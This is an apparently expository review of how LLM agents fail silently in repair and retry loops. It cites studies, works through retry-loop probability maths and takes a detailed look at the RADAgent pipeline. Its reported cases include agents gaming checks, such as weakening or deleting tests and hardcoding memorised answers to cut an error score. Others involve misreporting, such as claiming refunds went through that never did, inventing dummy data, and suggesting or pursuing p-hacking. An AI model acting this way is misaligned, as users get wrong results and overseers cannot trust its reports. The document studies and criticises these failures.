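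An agent can also make a sensible change that addresses the wrong cause. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes Claude Code debugging real incidents in a large technology company's messaging system. The agent's wrong guesses were reasonable inferences from incomplete information. Security rules kept it out of the live system, so it couldn't see the state in which the fault occurred, and each wrong guess led to another slow deployment. Lack of access was a factor in all five incidents that depended on the timing of simultaneous operations. In four of them, the agent also made a reasoning error that was corrected only with evidence from the live system.

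Wu describes how backups to an external disk failed for 60 days with a permission error. One attempted repair corrected file ownership that was wrong but unrelated to the error. The operating system was denying both the scheduled jobs and the diagnostic tools access to the disk. The tools returned empty output, which the investigators read as normal.

One advantage of these mistaken repairs was that the original error came back. A loop that keeps the failed step visible can therefore correct a wrong diagnosis, though it needs more attempts. Better information reduces the number of attempts. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) returned flagged runs to an earlier checkpoint and told the agent which outside check had failed. Success over 120 runs rose from 52% to 73%. The repairs broke no correct runs because the checks hadn't flagged any of them.

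### The change alters nothing else that matters

*SilentProbe* (2026) reports a case where a model got past an empty result by changing what it was searching for. The model searched a data service for records in "engineering" and got no rows. It tried the same word again, then dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 rows. The service had never shown the model which filter values it accepted, so guessing synonyms was unlikely to work. In 11 of the 94 runs where the service's last response was empty, the model had tried another value before answering, but none of those attempts recovered the data.

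A repair can also do damage outside the step it repairs. To fix a silent failure, Wu's system was given a helper function that retried failed commands. The way the function passed on exit codes caused a worse failure, silently stopping 20 scripts partway through.

The harness can make this premise true by letting the model change only resource parameters. Database queries allow part of the same protection. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces RADAR, software that runs and checks a data-analysis agent's operations. When a query fails, a model may rewrite it. Code then compares the data sources of the old and new queries, and rejects the rewrite if the sources differ or if it cannot identify them.

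This stops a repair from switching to another table that happens to work. It would not have stopped the model in *SilentProbe* from dropping the filter, because the query still reads the same table without it. RADAR also prompts the model to preserve the query's purpose, but whether the repair does so depends on the model's judgment.

### The step finishes and passes its checks

At InMarket, an advertising-data company, a pipeline ran for 11 days without an error while producing audience counts that were 40% wrong. In *Most pipeline monitoring checks if the job ran*, Arun (2026), an engineer who worked there, traces the fault to an ad network that had renamed a field without notice. The pipeline's join key stopped matching, but the join still ran, so the jobs finished, the tables loaded, and the monitoring showed green. A client noticed the problem because its campaign was performing badly.

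No agent was involved, but an agent triggered by errors would never have started. The pipeline finished and passed its checks every day because the checks covered only whether the jobs had run and the data had loaded. Arun adds that with billions of events a day, a 40% drop can look like normal variation for days.

In a second incident at the company, a job found the folder for the day's data, but the files had never arrived. It processed nothing, wrote an empty result and reported success. Three days of data disappeared before a client saw zeroes on a dashboard. Arun now compares the structure of incoming data with a stored definition before processing begins, and counts files and bytes instead of just checking that the folder exists.

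Agents that write their own queries can produce the same kind of result. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Claude Haiku 4.5, since superseded, wrote one query for each of 100 questions from the BIRD benchmark under each of three prompts. Of the 300 queries, 249 ran without an error but only 66 returned the right answer, so almost three-quarters of those that ran were wrong. The set-up was deliberately simple, and a system built to do well on BIRD should be wrong less often.

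The same study checked how the model had reached its right answers. A program compared the joins, filters and calculations in each query with those in a reference query. Of the 66 right answers, 35 came from queries that failed this comparison. A query might omit a filter that excludes nothing in today's data, then return a wrong answer when the data changes. Probably fewer than 35 of the queries were wrong, because the program also rejects valid queries that it cannot prove equivalent to the reference.

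Yan and colleagues found that most failures of a more elaborate agent were also silent. They examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly verifies its own analysis, scored zero. In 405 of them, it returned a wrong result that looked normal. One task called for two top-five rankings side by side, but the agent paired every entry in one with every entry in the other and returned 25 rows instead of five. With RADAR's checks, silent errors across the same 1,054 tasks fell to 289. Both systems used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

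A simple check can catch a gross error of this kind. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to average a measure of magnetic activity from three files without column names. The program read the first row of data as column names, and the merge that followed produced a table 260 times too long without raising an error. A rule that flags more than fivefold growth caught the problem on a 100-row sample, and the agent's next attempt passed. The same rule would have missed InMarket's fault, which made the counts smaller.

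Passing a check is also weak evidence that a result is right if the agent can change the check. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), an agent assigned to repair software tests sometimes got a passing run by weakening the tests' requirements or deleting tests.

An incomplete specification causes the opposite problem, where a check rejects correct results. In a first version of Necula's experiment, the instructions didn't specify how to label units and rankings, and the scoring program marked correct figures as wrong if the labels differed. This lowered the measured accuracy of runs with repair by 23.4 percentage points. If the agent had retried after every rejected answer, it would have tried to repair results that were already correct.

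### When the agent reports its own success

Some harnesses don't check the output and accept the agent's statement that the work is done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared such statements with the database in simulated customer-service tasks. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded. In a false success, the agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of one.

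| Type of task | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check whether the agent's actions had worked. Advani suggests that this independent check explains the low rate. The result is encouraging, but telecom was the only domain that had such a check, and its tasks may differ in other ways.

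A second model is poor at judging from the transcript whether a task succeeded. Advani tried five models as judges with several prompts. Their best score for separating false successes from real ones was 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confident closing words made the judges more likely to mark a task complete, whether or not it was.

### RADAgent: file checks in place of the model's report

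RADAgent does not let the model determine success. Guo, Reddy and colleagues (*RADAgent*, 2026) built it for RADseq, a method that compares many individuals cheaply by reading only the DNA near sites where a chosen enzyme cuts. They tested it on samples from 476 crayfish in 19 populations. The first eight of the pipeline's 16 steps turn raw DNA readings into a table of variants, the positions where individuals differ. The other eight filter that table down to a small panel of markers spread along the chromosomes.

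Every agent uses the same open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, which the paper doesn't name. The model runs on one graphics processor, so the genetic data never leave the laboratory's computers. Much stronger models are available now, including open ones.

Each step has its own instructions, message history and list of permitted tools. Before a step runs, the system confirms that its input files and programs exist, deletes partial output and works out how many files to expect. Afterwards, ordinary code checks that the files on disk exist, aren't empty and have a basic structure; a table of variants, for example, must contain at least one record. This check overrides whatever the model reported.

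Recovery from a failure has four layers:

1. The step's agent attempts a small fix, such as restoring a script's permission to run.
2. It executes the step again.
3. The orchestrator, which moves the pipeline from step to step, reruns the whole step once from a clean state.
4. A separate repair agent takes over.

The repair agent reads the step's instructions and logs and assigns the fault to one of six categories, such as missing software, a full disk or a corrupt file. It then applies one fix, preferring the mildest that fits. From mildest to most drastic, the fixes are changing permissions or deleting leftover files, editing paths and parameters, repairing the script, writing a new script, removing corrupt outputs and switching to a different tool. The agent then repeats the step's checks and reports whether it was able to apply a fix.

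Limiting the agent to one fix makes it easier to tell whether that fix removed the cause. The order of the fixes is less reassuring, because editing a parameter ranks as milder than correcting a typo in a script. Yet Guo and colleagues note that filter settings alone can substantially change the conclusions drawn from the same DNA.

The limit also isn't fully enforced. In nine past uses, the repair agent reported six fixes. Five passed validation, but only four kept strictly to one change. In two of the three uses without a reported fix, both early in development, the agent tried to write to protected locations, but this didn't affect the main dataset.

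In 11 of 16 pipeline runs, the file checks rescued a total of 15 valid outputs that the model had not reported as successes. The model had reported a failure in nine of these cases, and in the other six it had finished the work but then used up its 200 permitted tool calls. Without the checks, each case would have led to an unnecessary retry or stopped the pipeline. The rescues saved an estimated 4.6 hours of computing.

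"Valid" here means that the files passed the checks, which are shallow by design. When the team planted six types of fault across the 16 steps, the checks caught 39 of the 87 applicable faults, or 45%. The checks are good at finding missing and empty files, but they missed some files in the wrong format or cut off mid-line.

Comparing files with stored reference outputs worked much better and caught all 12 that had a valid structure but wrong numbers. However, this requires someone to have already processed the same input correctly. A laboratory can use reference outputs to check that the software still works on a test dataset, but it has none for new crayfish samples.

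The team tested the recovery layers by planting five faults:

| Planted fault | Response | Reported status | Output right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input, backup available | Repair agent fixed it | Success | Yes |
| Missing input, no backup | Five retries, no call to the repair agent | Timeout | No output |
| Error in a script | Step's agent fixed it | Success | Yes |
| Leftover file from an earlier run | Step's agent removed it | Success | Yes |
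| Corrupt table of variants | Step's agent substituted the wrong file | Success | No |

A repair can meet most of the argument's conditions and still be wrong, as happened with the corrupt table. The input was corrupt, replacing it removed the corruption, and the step finished. But the replacement contained the wrong data, so the repair changed something that mattered.

The researchers had switched off the file checks to study the recovery layers alone, so this test doesn't show that the complete system would have reported a success. The checks might not have helped, though, since they test whether a file exists and has the right structure, and a file with the wrong contents can pass both.

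### When "converged" is wrong

A scientific program's report that it has converged is also a check, and repair systems such as AutoDFT rely on it. *Detecting False Self-Consistency in Density-Functional Calculations* (Sotoudeh, 2026) measured how often that report is misleading. The study used no language model, so its results describe the stopping criterion that repair systems rely on, not how well an agent performs.

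A density functional theory program stops when successive rounds of calculation agree. It is meant to find the state with the lowest energy, but the rounds can also agree on a state with higher energy. Sotoudeh's test checks for this by restarting from the electron state that the program returned, using a method that searches for lower energy instead of agreement between rounds. The calculation fails the test if its energy drops by more than ten times the tolerance it had supposedly met.

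Sotoudeh applied the test to 339 calculations reported as converged, all on magnetic oxides from the Materials Project, a public database. In 57 of them (16.8%), the energy could still fall by more than that threshold. In 49 of those 57, it fell steadily from the start. In the other eight, it rose slightly before falling, so a lower state existed, but the program might have stopped at a local minimum.

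In addition to the errors in energy, ten materials changed from metals to insulators when the calculation continued to the lower state. The 57 failures exclude compounds containing tungsten, which behaved abnormally with one of the settings. Including them gives a failure rate between 17% and 20%, depending on that setting.

For cobalt oxide, from a separate set of 22 materials, the program stopped by accident. The calculated energy was still rising and falling, with successive changes of +3.4, −0.70 and +0.42 thousandths of an electronvolt. The next change happened to be +0.06, below the tolerance of 0.1, so the program reported convergence. The result was a metallic state, but the test found an insulating state 0.79 electronvolts lower in energy.

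A stricter tolerance doesn't necessarily help. A calculation for uranium dioxide stopped at the same false state whether the tolerance was $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-7}$ electronvolts. Running the program again doesn't necessarily help either. When Sotoudeh restarted 56 of the failed calculations with unchanged settings, the energy did not drop sufficiently in 41 of them. An agent that checked its repair with such a restart would usually get the same wrong answer.

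The failure rate was 63% for compounds containing cobalt but 5 to 6% for those containing manganese or nickel. Repair agents are most likely to work on difficult materials, so false convergence could be more common among repaired calculations than in this sample, which contained no repairs. The 16.8% does not measure the database's error rate, because Sotoudeh recalculated the materials with modified settings and a single starting magnetic arrangement.

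A workflow could run the test automatically after each calculation, which would roughly double the computation needed. The test would catch many false successes that leave no error in the log, but passing it would not prove that the result is right. A cobalt oxide run started from a different calculation passed the test in a nearly metallic state 0.60 electronvolts above the insulating one.

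## Retrying until a check passes, and errors across many steps

A check that accepts some wrong outputs is more likely to let one through in a retry loop than when the harness applies it once. The loop discards every output the check rejects and stops at the first one it accepts, even if that output is wrong.

Suppose each repair attempt has a 60% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The check accepts every correct output and 55% of wrong ones, which is about the share of planted faults that RADAgent's file checks missed. With a single attempt, the pipeline delivers a correct table on 60% of nights and a wrong one on 22%. On the other 18%, the check rejects the output and the pipeline halts.

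| Attempts allowed | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Halted (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60.0 | 22.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 26.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 72.7 | 26.7 | 0.6 |
| Unlimited | 73.2 | 26.8 | 0.0 |

Of the tables the loop delivers, 26.8% are wrong, whether they come from the first attempt or a retry. But retries replace halts, which somebody would notice, with deliveries that are wrong at that same rate.

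Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If an attempt is right with probability $p$, and the check accepts right outputs at rate $\tau$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, then an attempt passes with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. The chance that a loop of up to $N$ attempts delivers a right output is

$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

As $N$ grows, this approaches $\tau p/s$, here 0.6/0.82 or 73.2%, and more attempts can't raise it above that. A better check would raise the limit. If the check accepted 10% of wrong outputs instead of 55%, unlimited retries would deliver a wrong table on 6% of nights.

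The loop does much worse when no parameter change can produce a correct output, as when the supplier sent only half of last night's trips. A single attempt then passes a wrong table 55% of the time. With up to three attempts, this rises to $1 - 0.45^3$, or 91%, so a three-attempt limit doesn't protect the output here.

### Attempts that depend on each other

Real attempts are rarely independent, because they all face the same fault. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance per attempt of repairing three-quarters of faults and no chance of repairing the rest. Its average success rate is still 60%, and a single attempt still delivers a wrong table on 22% of nights and halts on 18%. But unlimited retries now deliver a wrong table on 34% of nights, up from 27% with independent attempts. Most nights that reach a second attempt have a fault the agent can't repair, so two-thirds of the tables from later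 attempts are wrong.

This can make the second attempt do more harm than good even when the first was worthwhile. Suppose a halt does no harm and a wrong table does twice as much harm as a right one does good. Over 100 nights, the first attempt gives 60 right tables and 22 wrong ones, a net gain equal to 16 right tables. The second adds 5.4 right and 6.9 wrong, a net loss equal to 8.4 right tables.

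Dependence between attempts can also reduce the harm from retrying. If an agent produces the same output every time, a check written in code gives the same result every time, so retrying wastes time but doesn't let more errors through. When the agent can't produce a right output, three identical attempts pass a wrong table 55% of the time, the same as a single attempt, compared with 91% for three independent attempts.

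Retrying is riskier when the agent learns from rejections. If the check's message is "row count below 80,000", the agent can look for a change that raises the row count, and its wrong outputs become more likely to pass with each attempt. But hiding the message would also make it harder for an agent to find the real cause.

### Experiments on resampling

In this kind of loop, which researchers call resampling, a model generates new answers until one passes a verifier. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested it on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks with automatic tests. Models wrote at least 200 programs per task, and the researchers ran the programs that passed HumanEval's tests on a much larger set of hidden tests. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also turned decimals into whole numbers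 passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

For some weaker models, even unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The researchers also calculated the best number of attempts, assuming that computing was free and that a hidden bug did four times as much harm as a correct program did good. It was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in that comparison, and it fell to zero when the harm from a bug was high enough.

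False passes became more common as the number of attempts grew, for the same reason as in the example with unfixable faults. Easy tasks passed early, and more wrong programs passed on the hard tasks that remained. The rate rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues found no explanation for the difference. Newer models have replaced all of these models.

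Later work measured the dependence between attempts. Llama 3 8B solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. Iyengar found that the real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) combines the range of answers a model can produce with the verifier's error rates to calculate how far a selection method falls short of the best possible one.

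Adding more judges to the check helps more on some tasks than on others. Iyengar compared one vote with nine, drawn from a pool of eight language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine votes raised the share of right answers by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, they changed it by at most 0.3 points. A third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 convinced at least six of the eight judges, so most of the extra votes on those answers repeated the same mistake.

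Upgrading the model can make a fixed check less effective. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna 7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A miss rate measured with an old model therefore can't be assumed to hold for a new one. The stronger model can still deliver fewer wrong programs overall. At those rates, if the stronger model is right 90% of the time, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong, compared with 8% for a weak model that is right 15% of the time.

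### Passing the test without doing the task

In these experiments, wrong answers passed mostly by accident. An agent trying to improve a score may also find a way to do so that doesn't help with the task. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 three runs each to reduce an error score on data about Quran recitation. Each run ended after 30 experiments or an hour. The average error was 0.007 for GPT-5.5 and 0.078 for Claude.

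GPT-5.5's programs contained between 19 and 41 six-digit numbers written directly into the code, while Claude's contained none. Some of these numbers were memorised answers, though others may have been legitimate constants. Choosing by score alone would have meant picking the programs with built-in answers, which can't help with new data. Three runs per model are too few to show how often either model does this, and both companies have since released stronger models.

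A repair can also pass its tests while leaving the original problem in place. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems on 150 security tasks. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, a small and long-superseded OpenAI model. The runs produced 1,030 usable records. In 252 of them, the code passed the functional tests but a security scanner or risk-scoring program flagged it. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures.

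In one task, a program let outside input reach a system command, so an attacker could run their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The code still passed the tests because they used only harmless inputs. Across the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection in 82, added an inadequate one in 36, and created a new weakness in 52.

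The 170 cases are 16.5% of the traces, but this is not an estimate of how often agents fail silently, because the researchers chose tasks to cover many kinds of failure and reviewed only the code that a tool had flagged. Stricter checks also produce false alarms, which made up a third of the flagged cases.

### How errors add up over a pipeline

Even a low rate of undetected errors matters in a long pipeline. Suppose a step crashes on 7.5% of nights and the unlimited retry loop from the first example repairs it. The loop gets 26.8% of those repairs wrong, so the step produces a wrong output on about 2% of nights. With ten such steps, the share of runs that contain at least one error is

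$$1 - 0.98^{10} = 18.3\%$$

To keep that share below 5%, each step would need an error rate of about 0.5%.

The calculation assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors occur independently, and that each error affects the final output without being detected along the way. Without independence, the share of runs containing an error could rise only slightly above 18.3%, to 20% if no run had more than one error. A shared cause, such as an agent that misreads the same column in every step, would lower the share by concentrating the errors in fewer runs. In the extreme case, 2% of runs would contain all of them.

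The assumption that nothing exposes an error is more doubtful. A later step can reveal an earlier error if it needs something the error destroyed, as when a join finds no matching keys. If each later step has a 10% chance of revealing an earlier error, 11.7% of ten-step runs finish with an unnoticed error and 6.6% stop because a later step reveals one. Any of the nine later steps can reveal an error in the first step, but few or none follow the last steps, so those depend most on their own checks.

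Some errors will probably never be noticed. If a filter removes 10% of the trips evenly across the city, every later step can still process the table. When a later step does crash, the agent may repair the crash without fixing the error that caused it, as it did when it skipped the districts without trips.

*Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues, December 2025) measured each step of an analysis separately. The task was to prepare a measurement of Higgs bosons that decay into two photons, using public data from the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. A supervisor agent instructed a coding agent and reviewed its work. Both used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since superseded. When the code failed, the error went back to the supervisor, with up to five corrections allowed. In early trials, the researchers had found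 that further rounds rarely helped.

The agents made 219 attempts at each of three steps. An output counted as a success only if it exactly matched a reference solution. They succeeded in 58% of attempts at preparing the data, 88% at separating likely Higgs events from background, and 74% at sorting events into categories. The failures were of several kinds:

| Failure | Preparation | Separation | Sorting |
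|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All data weights zero | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate file not found | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| Error in calling a function | 1 | 3 | 26 |
| Code that misread the task | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Invented dummy data | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong name for a data field | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A weight sets how much an event counts, so if every weight is zero, no event contributes to the result. Dummy data can have the right shape without describing real collisions. These two errors account for 64 of the 175 failures, and neither necessarily causes an error message. Comparison with the reference solution revealed them here, but a new analysis has no reference solution. One line of code could reject a table in which every weight is zero, but someone would have to anticipate that error.

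Each step in the study started from correct inputs, even if the previous step had failed. If the agents had run all three steps in sequence with the same success rates, about 38% of runs would have been correct throughout. The real figure could differ, because a later step might expose a bad input. For example, rescaling weights that add up to zero means dividing by zero. But in NumPy, this normally produces a warning and a column of invalid values instead of a crash, so even this obvious fault might not stop the pipeline.

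Passing work between agents doesn't necessarily expose errors either. In one of the security tasks, a planning agent left out the requirement that file paths stay inside a safe folder. The coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent approved the result after checking only that it worked. Of the 115 silent failures that Bai and colleagues confirmed in multi-agent systems, 87 began in planning or design and got past a reviewer. These counts don't give the reviewers' miss rate, because they leave out the flaws that reviewers caught.

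### Varying an analysis until the result looks acceptable

P-hacking is the statistical version of this retrying, in which someone changes an analysis until the result is statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, a test gives a significant result 5% of the time when no effect exists. Someone who tries 20 independent analyses of data with no real effect therefore has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of getting at least one significant result. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for a loop that cannot produce a right output, except that the check accepts 5% of wrong outputs instead of 55%.

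A repair agent can do the same thing without any statistical test. Suppose the taxi pipeline accepts a nightly total only if it is within 10% of the previous week's, and a storm cuts trips by 20%, so the correct table fails the check. An agent that can change the time filter could extend the window from 24 hours to 27. If trips were spread evenly, this would raise the total to 90% of the previous week's. The check would then pass, and the report would understate the storm's effect.

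Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, recorded how such a bias develops. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents the same data but opposing beliefs about four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for welfare. They instructed every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and chose one of the 100 models to report.

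In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew over the following rounds and widened again when the agents chose what to report. On the immigration question, the agents' final estimates were 0.020 apart, about 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A gap of 0.008 remained even when the team shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and welfare attitudes.

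Reviewing the final reports would not have revealed this bias. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses, and most of the human experts who rated a sample of 40 passed 31 of them. Each analysis could be defensible by itself, and the bias came from which one the agent reported.

In two other experiments, beliefs alone had less effect. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on the same immigration question, 20 times each. A stated belief changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or conclusions. An explicit instruction to look for supporting results raised the share of Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, although the estimates barely changed. The agent mostly left out the rule it should have used to turn the estimates into a conclusion.

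In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) made 4,946 runs with two Claude and two Qwen models on three datasets. Agents told to search for support, using methods close to p-hacking, supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than sceptical agents. Agents that merely expected the hypothesis to be true differed only modestly from those that expected it to be false. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, but the gaps persisted among the runs it approved. Newer models have replaced those used in all three experiments.

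Task design may explain why beliefs mattered more in the experiment by Miao and colleagues. Each agent had to try 100 models and report one, which gave a preference many chances to influence the result. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, agents delivered dozens of estimates per run. A repair loop is closer to the design Miao and colleagues used, because it discards every output except the one that passes.

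*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that staff at Meta use to analyse A/B tests, which compare versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent suggested p-hacking techniques such as removing days with unfavourable readings. Some users asked for this themselves, including one who wanted a valid reason to exclude a date because the result would be significant without it. The paper gives no rate, but notes that an analyst's time used to limit such searches and that another comparison now takes seconds.

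### Remedies and their costs

Meta's agent may look anywhere while debugging, but Daley and colleagues argue that product launch decisions should rest on measures, success criteria and a duration chosen before the test begins. The model selects which procedures to run, and ordinary code calculates every number in the report's tables and figures. This narrower interface makes some analyses impossible. In a data pipeline, fixing every analysis parameter would prevent the agent from extending the night to 27 hours, but it would also prevent necessary repairs, such as using a new join key.

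Fixing only some choices in advance leaves room for bias. Bertran and colleagues specified beforehand the quantity each agent had to estimate, and the agents still reached opposite conclusions by choosing different variables and methods. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists retry policies among the choices researchers can vary with little effort, which is a reason to set the retry limit beforehand too.

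Committing to an analysis also means little if the researcher has already seen the result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses this by having researchers commit before the model they will run it on is released. The owner of a nightly pipeline can do something similar with little extra work by freezing the repaired settings tonight and testing them on tomorrow's data, which the agent couldn't have tuned them to fit. This adds a day's delay, and the test won't reveal a problem that affected only tonight's file.

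The harness can save every attempt, including the settings and the rejected output, so a reader can see whether a table passed on the first try or the ninth. Logging doesn't prevent selection, and it helps only if somebody reads the log. Meta audits completed sessions for requests and proposals that search for significance.

Miao and colleagues use such logs to calculate an m-value, which measures how extreme a reported result is among the results of many plausible analyses of the same data. The m-value is twice the share of analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction, so a value of 0.03 puts a result in the most extreme 3%. Building the comparison set for one question cost about $100. The m-value depends on which agents produced that set, and it can't show that a result is wrong, because the best analysis may be unusual.

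A weak check inside the loop is less of a problem if an independent one follows it. In *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications* (2025), Liu, Abulawi and colleagues built agents on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both since superseded, to predict a heat limit that matters for nuclear reactor safety. The loop in their multi-agent system corrects each script only until it runs without an error, but the benchmark also requires a test on data that participants haven't seen. The agents' model predicted about as accurately as one built by experts.

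The harness has to run the held-out check only after the retry loop ends. Suppose the agent has three attempts but cannot produce a correct output, and a second, independent check catches half of the wrong outputs. A wrong table gets through 45% of the time if the harness applies this check once after the loop, but 62% of the time if it also uses the check to decide whether to retry.

Held-out checks need data or known answers that the agent could otherwise have used, and they sometimes reject correct outputs. In Iyengar's example from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an agent with one attempt per bug fixed 32.5% of them. The rate fell to 25.1% when a language-model verifier filtered the agent's patches, because the verifier rejected some correct ones.

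## When an agent explains a failure

A repair agent usually leaves a written explanation with its output, and an engineer may rely on it when deciding whether to accept the repair. The explanation can contain four things. Suppose the taxi pipeline's joining step runs out of memory and the agent doubles the limit.

| Part | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the log | "The join ran out of memory at 02:14." | Compare it with the log |
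| Diagnosis | "The data has outgrown the memory limit." | Change only that cause and run the step again |
| Account of the agent's reasoning | "I compared the row count with last week's, then decided." | Compare it with the recorded tool calls |
| Justification of the repair | "More memory is safe because it won't change the output." | Find out what the setting affects |

Some parts of an agent's explanation can be right while others are wrong. An agent can summarise a log accurately but misdiagnose the fault, or choose a safe repair based on a wrong diagnosis. Its account of its own reasoning is the hardest part to check. Recorded tool calls can confirm that the agent compared row counts, for example, but they can't show whether the comparison influenced its decision.

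### Why a successful repair doesn't confirm the diagnosis

Suppose the join divides 10 million trips among 200 tasks, sending all trips from each pick-up zone to the same task. An update to the taxi meters has left the zone blank in 4 million trips. The pipeline records each blank as zone 0, which the zone table lists as "unknown". One task therefore receives 4 million rows and needs 8 GB of memory, but the limit is 4 GB. Engineers call this a skewed join, because one key has far more rows than the rest.

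The agent concludes that the data has outgrown the limit and doubles it, and the step finishes. However, it would have finished whether the cause was general growth or one overloaded task. Let $A$ be the agent's diagnosis, $B$ the skewed join and $E$ the new evidence. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

If both diagnoses predict success equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the repair leaves the odds between them unchanged.

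A stronger test changes only the named cause, with the expected result written down in advance. The harness restores the same trips and the 4 GB limit, spreads the zone 0 rows over 40 tasks, and runs the join again. The step should finish if skew caused the crash, and crash again if growth did. If the chance of finishing is 90% in the first case and 5% in the second, a finished run multiplies the odds in favour of skew by 18. An engineer who was 50% sure of skew before the test would then be about 95% sure. The test also needs a control, in which the join runs again with nothing changed. If that run finishes too, the original crash may have had a temporary cause.

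Doubling the memory is still a reasonable way to get the step running, and Pinterest's scheduler does much the same without a diagnosis. But treating the explanation as confirmed is harmful, because then nobody looks for the faulty meters.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes a similar test for claims about why agents fail. Researchers would restore an agent to a point partway through its run, change only the part of its history said to have caused the failure, and let it continue. For example, they might correct an early mistake or replace a long exchange with neutral text of the same length.

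Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example of how reading only finished transcripts can mislead researchers. In a set of agent-safety tests, 84.6% of the tasks delivered the attack through a service's response, so that route's 84.9% share of the successful attacks doesn't show that it is especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found no clear difference between the routes.

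A restored run can differ from the original if the saved state is incomplete. The two researchers saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, then restored five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final score was the same in all cases, so comparing scores would not have revealed the problem. The test did not include a language model, so the effect on an agent's behaviour remains unmeasured. Similarly, restoring a data pipeline's tables would not be enough to reproduce a step that also reads the clock or a live web service.

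### How often models find the cause

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well models can diagnose an agent failure by reading the transcript. For each of its 184 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents, the model must name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best models of the time found that step in fewer than 10% of cases.

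Newer models do much better but still miss the faulty step at least about half the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models in October. The short transcripts averaged nine steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Right step, short (%) | Right step, long (%) | Right agent, short (%) | Right agent, long (%) |
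|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 | 25 | 62 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52 | 36 | 65 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 | 29 | 57 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46 | 39 | 62 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 36 | 67 | 82 |

The percentages for long transcripts are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the models were tested on only 28 of them. If so, the scores of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by one transcript. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

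*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps to their sources and effects. With this method, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, found the right step in 52.7% of all the transcripts, compared with 17.9% when it read each transcript in one go. It came within three steps in 71.7%. On the longest transcripts, with 33 to 130 steps, it found the exact step in only 17.2%.

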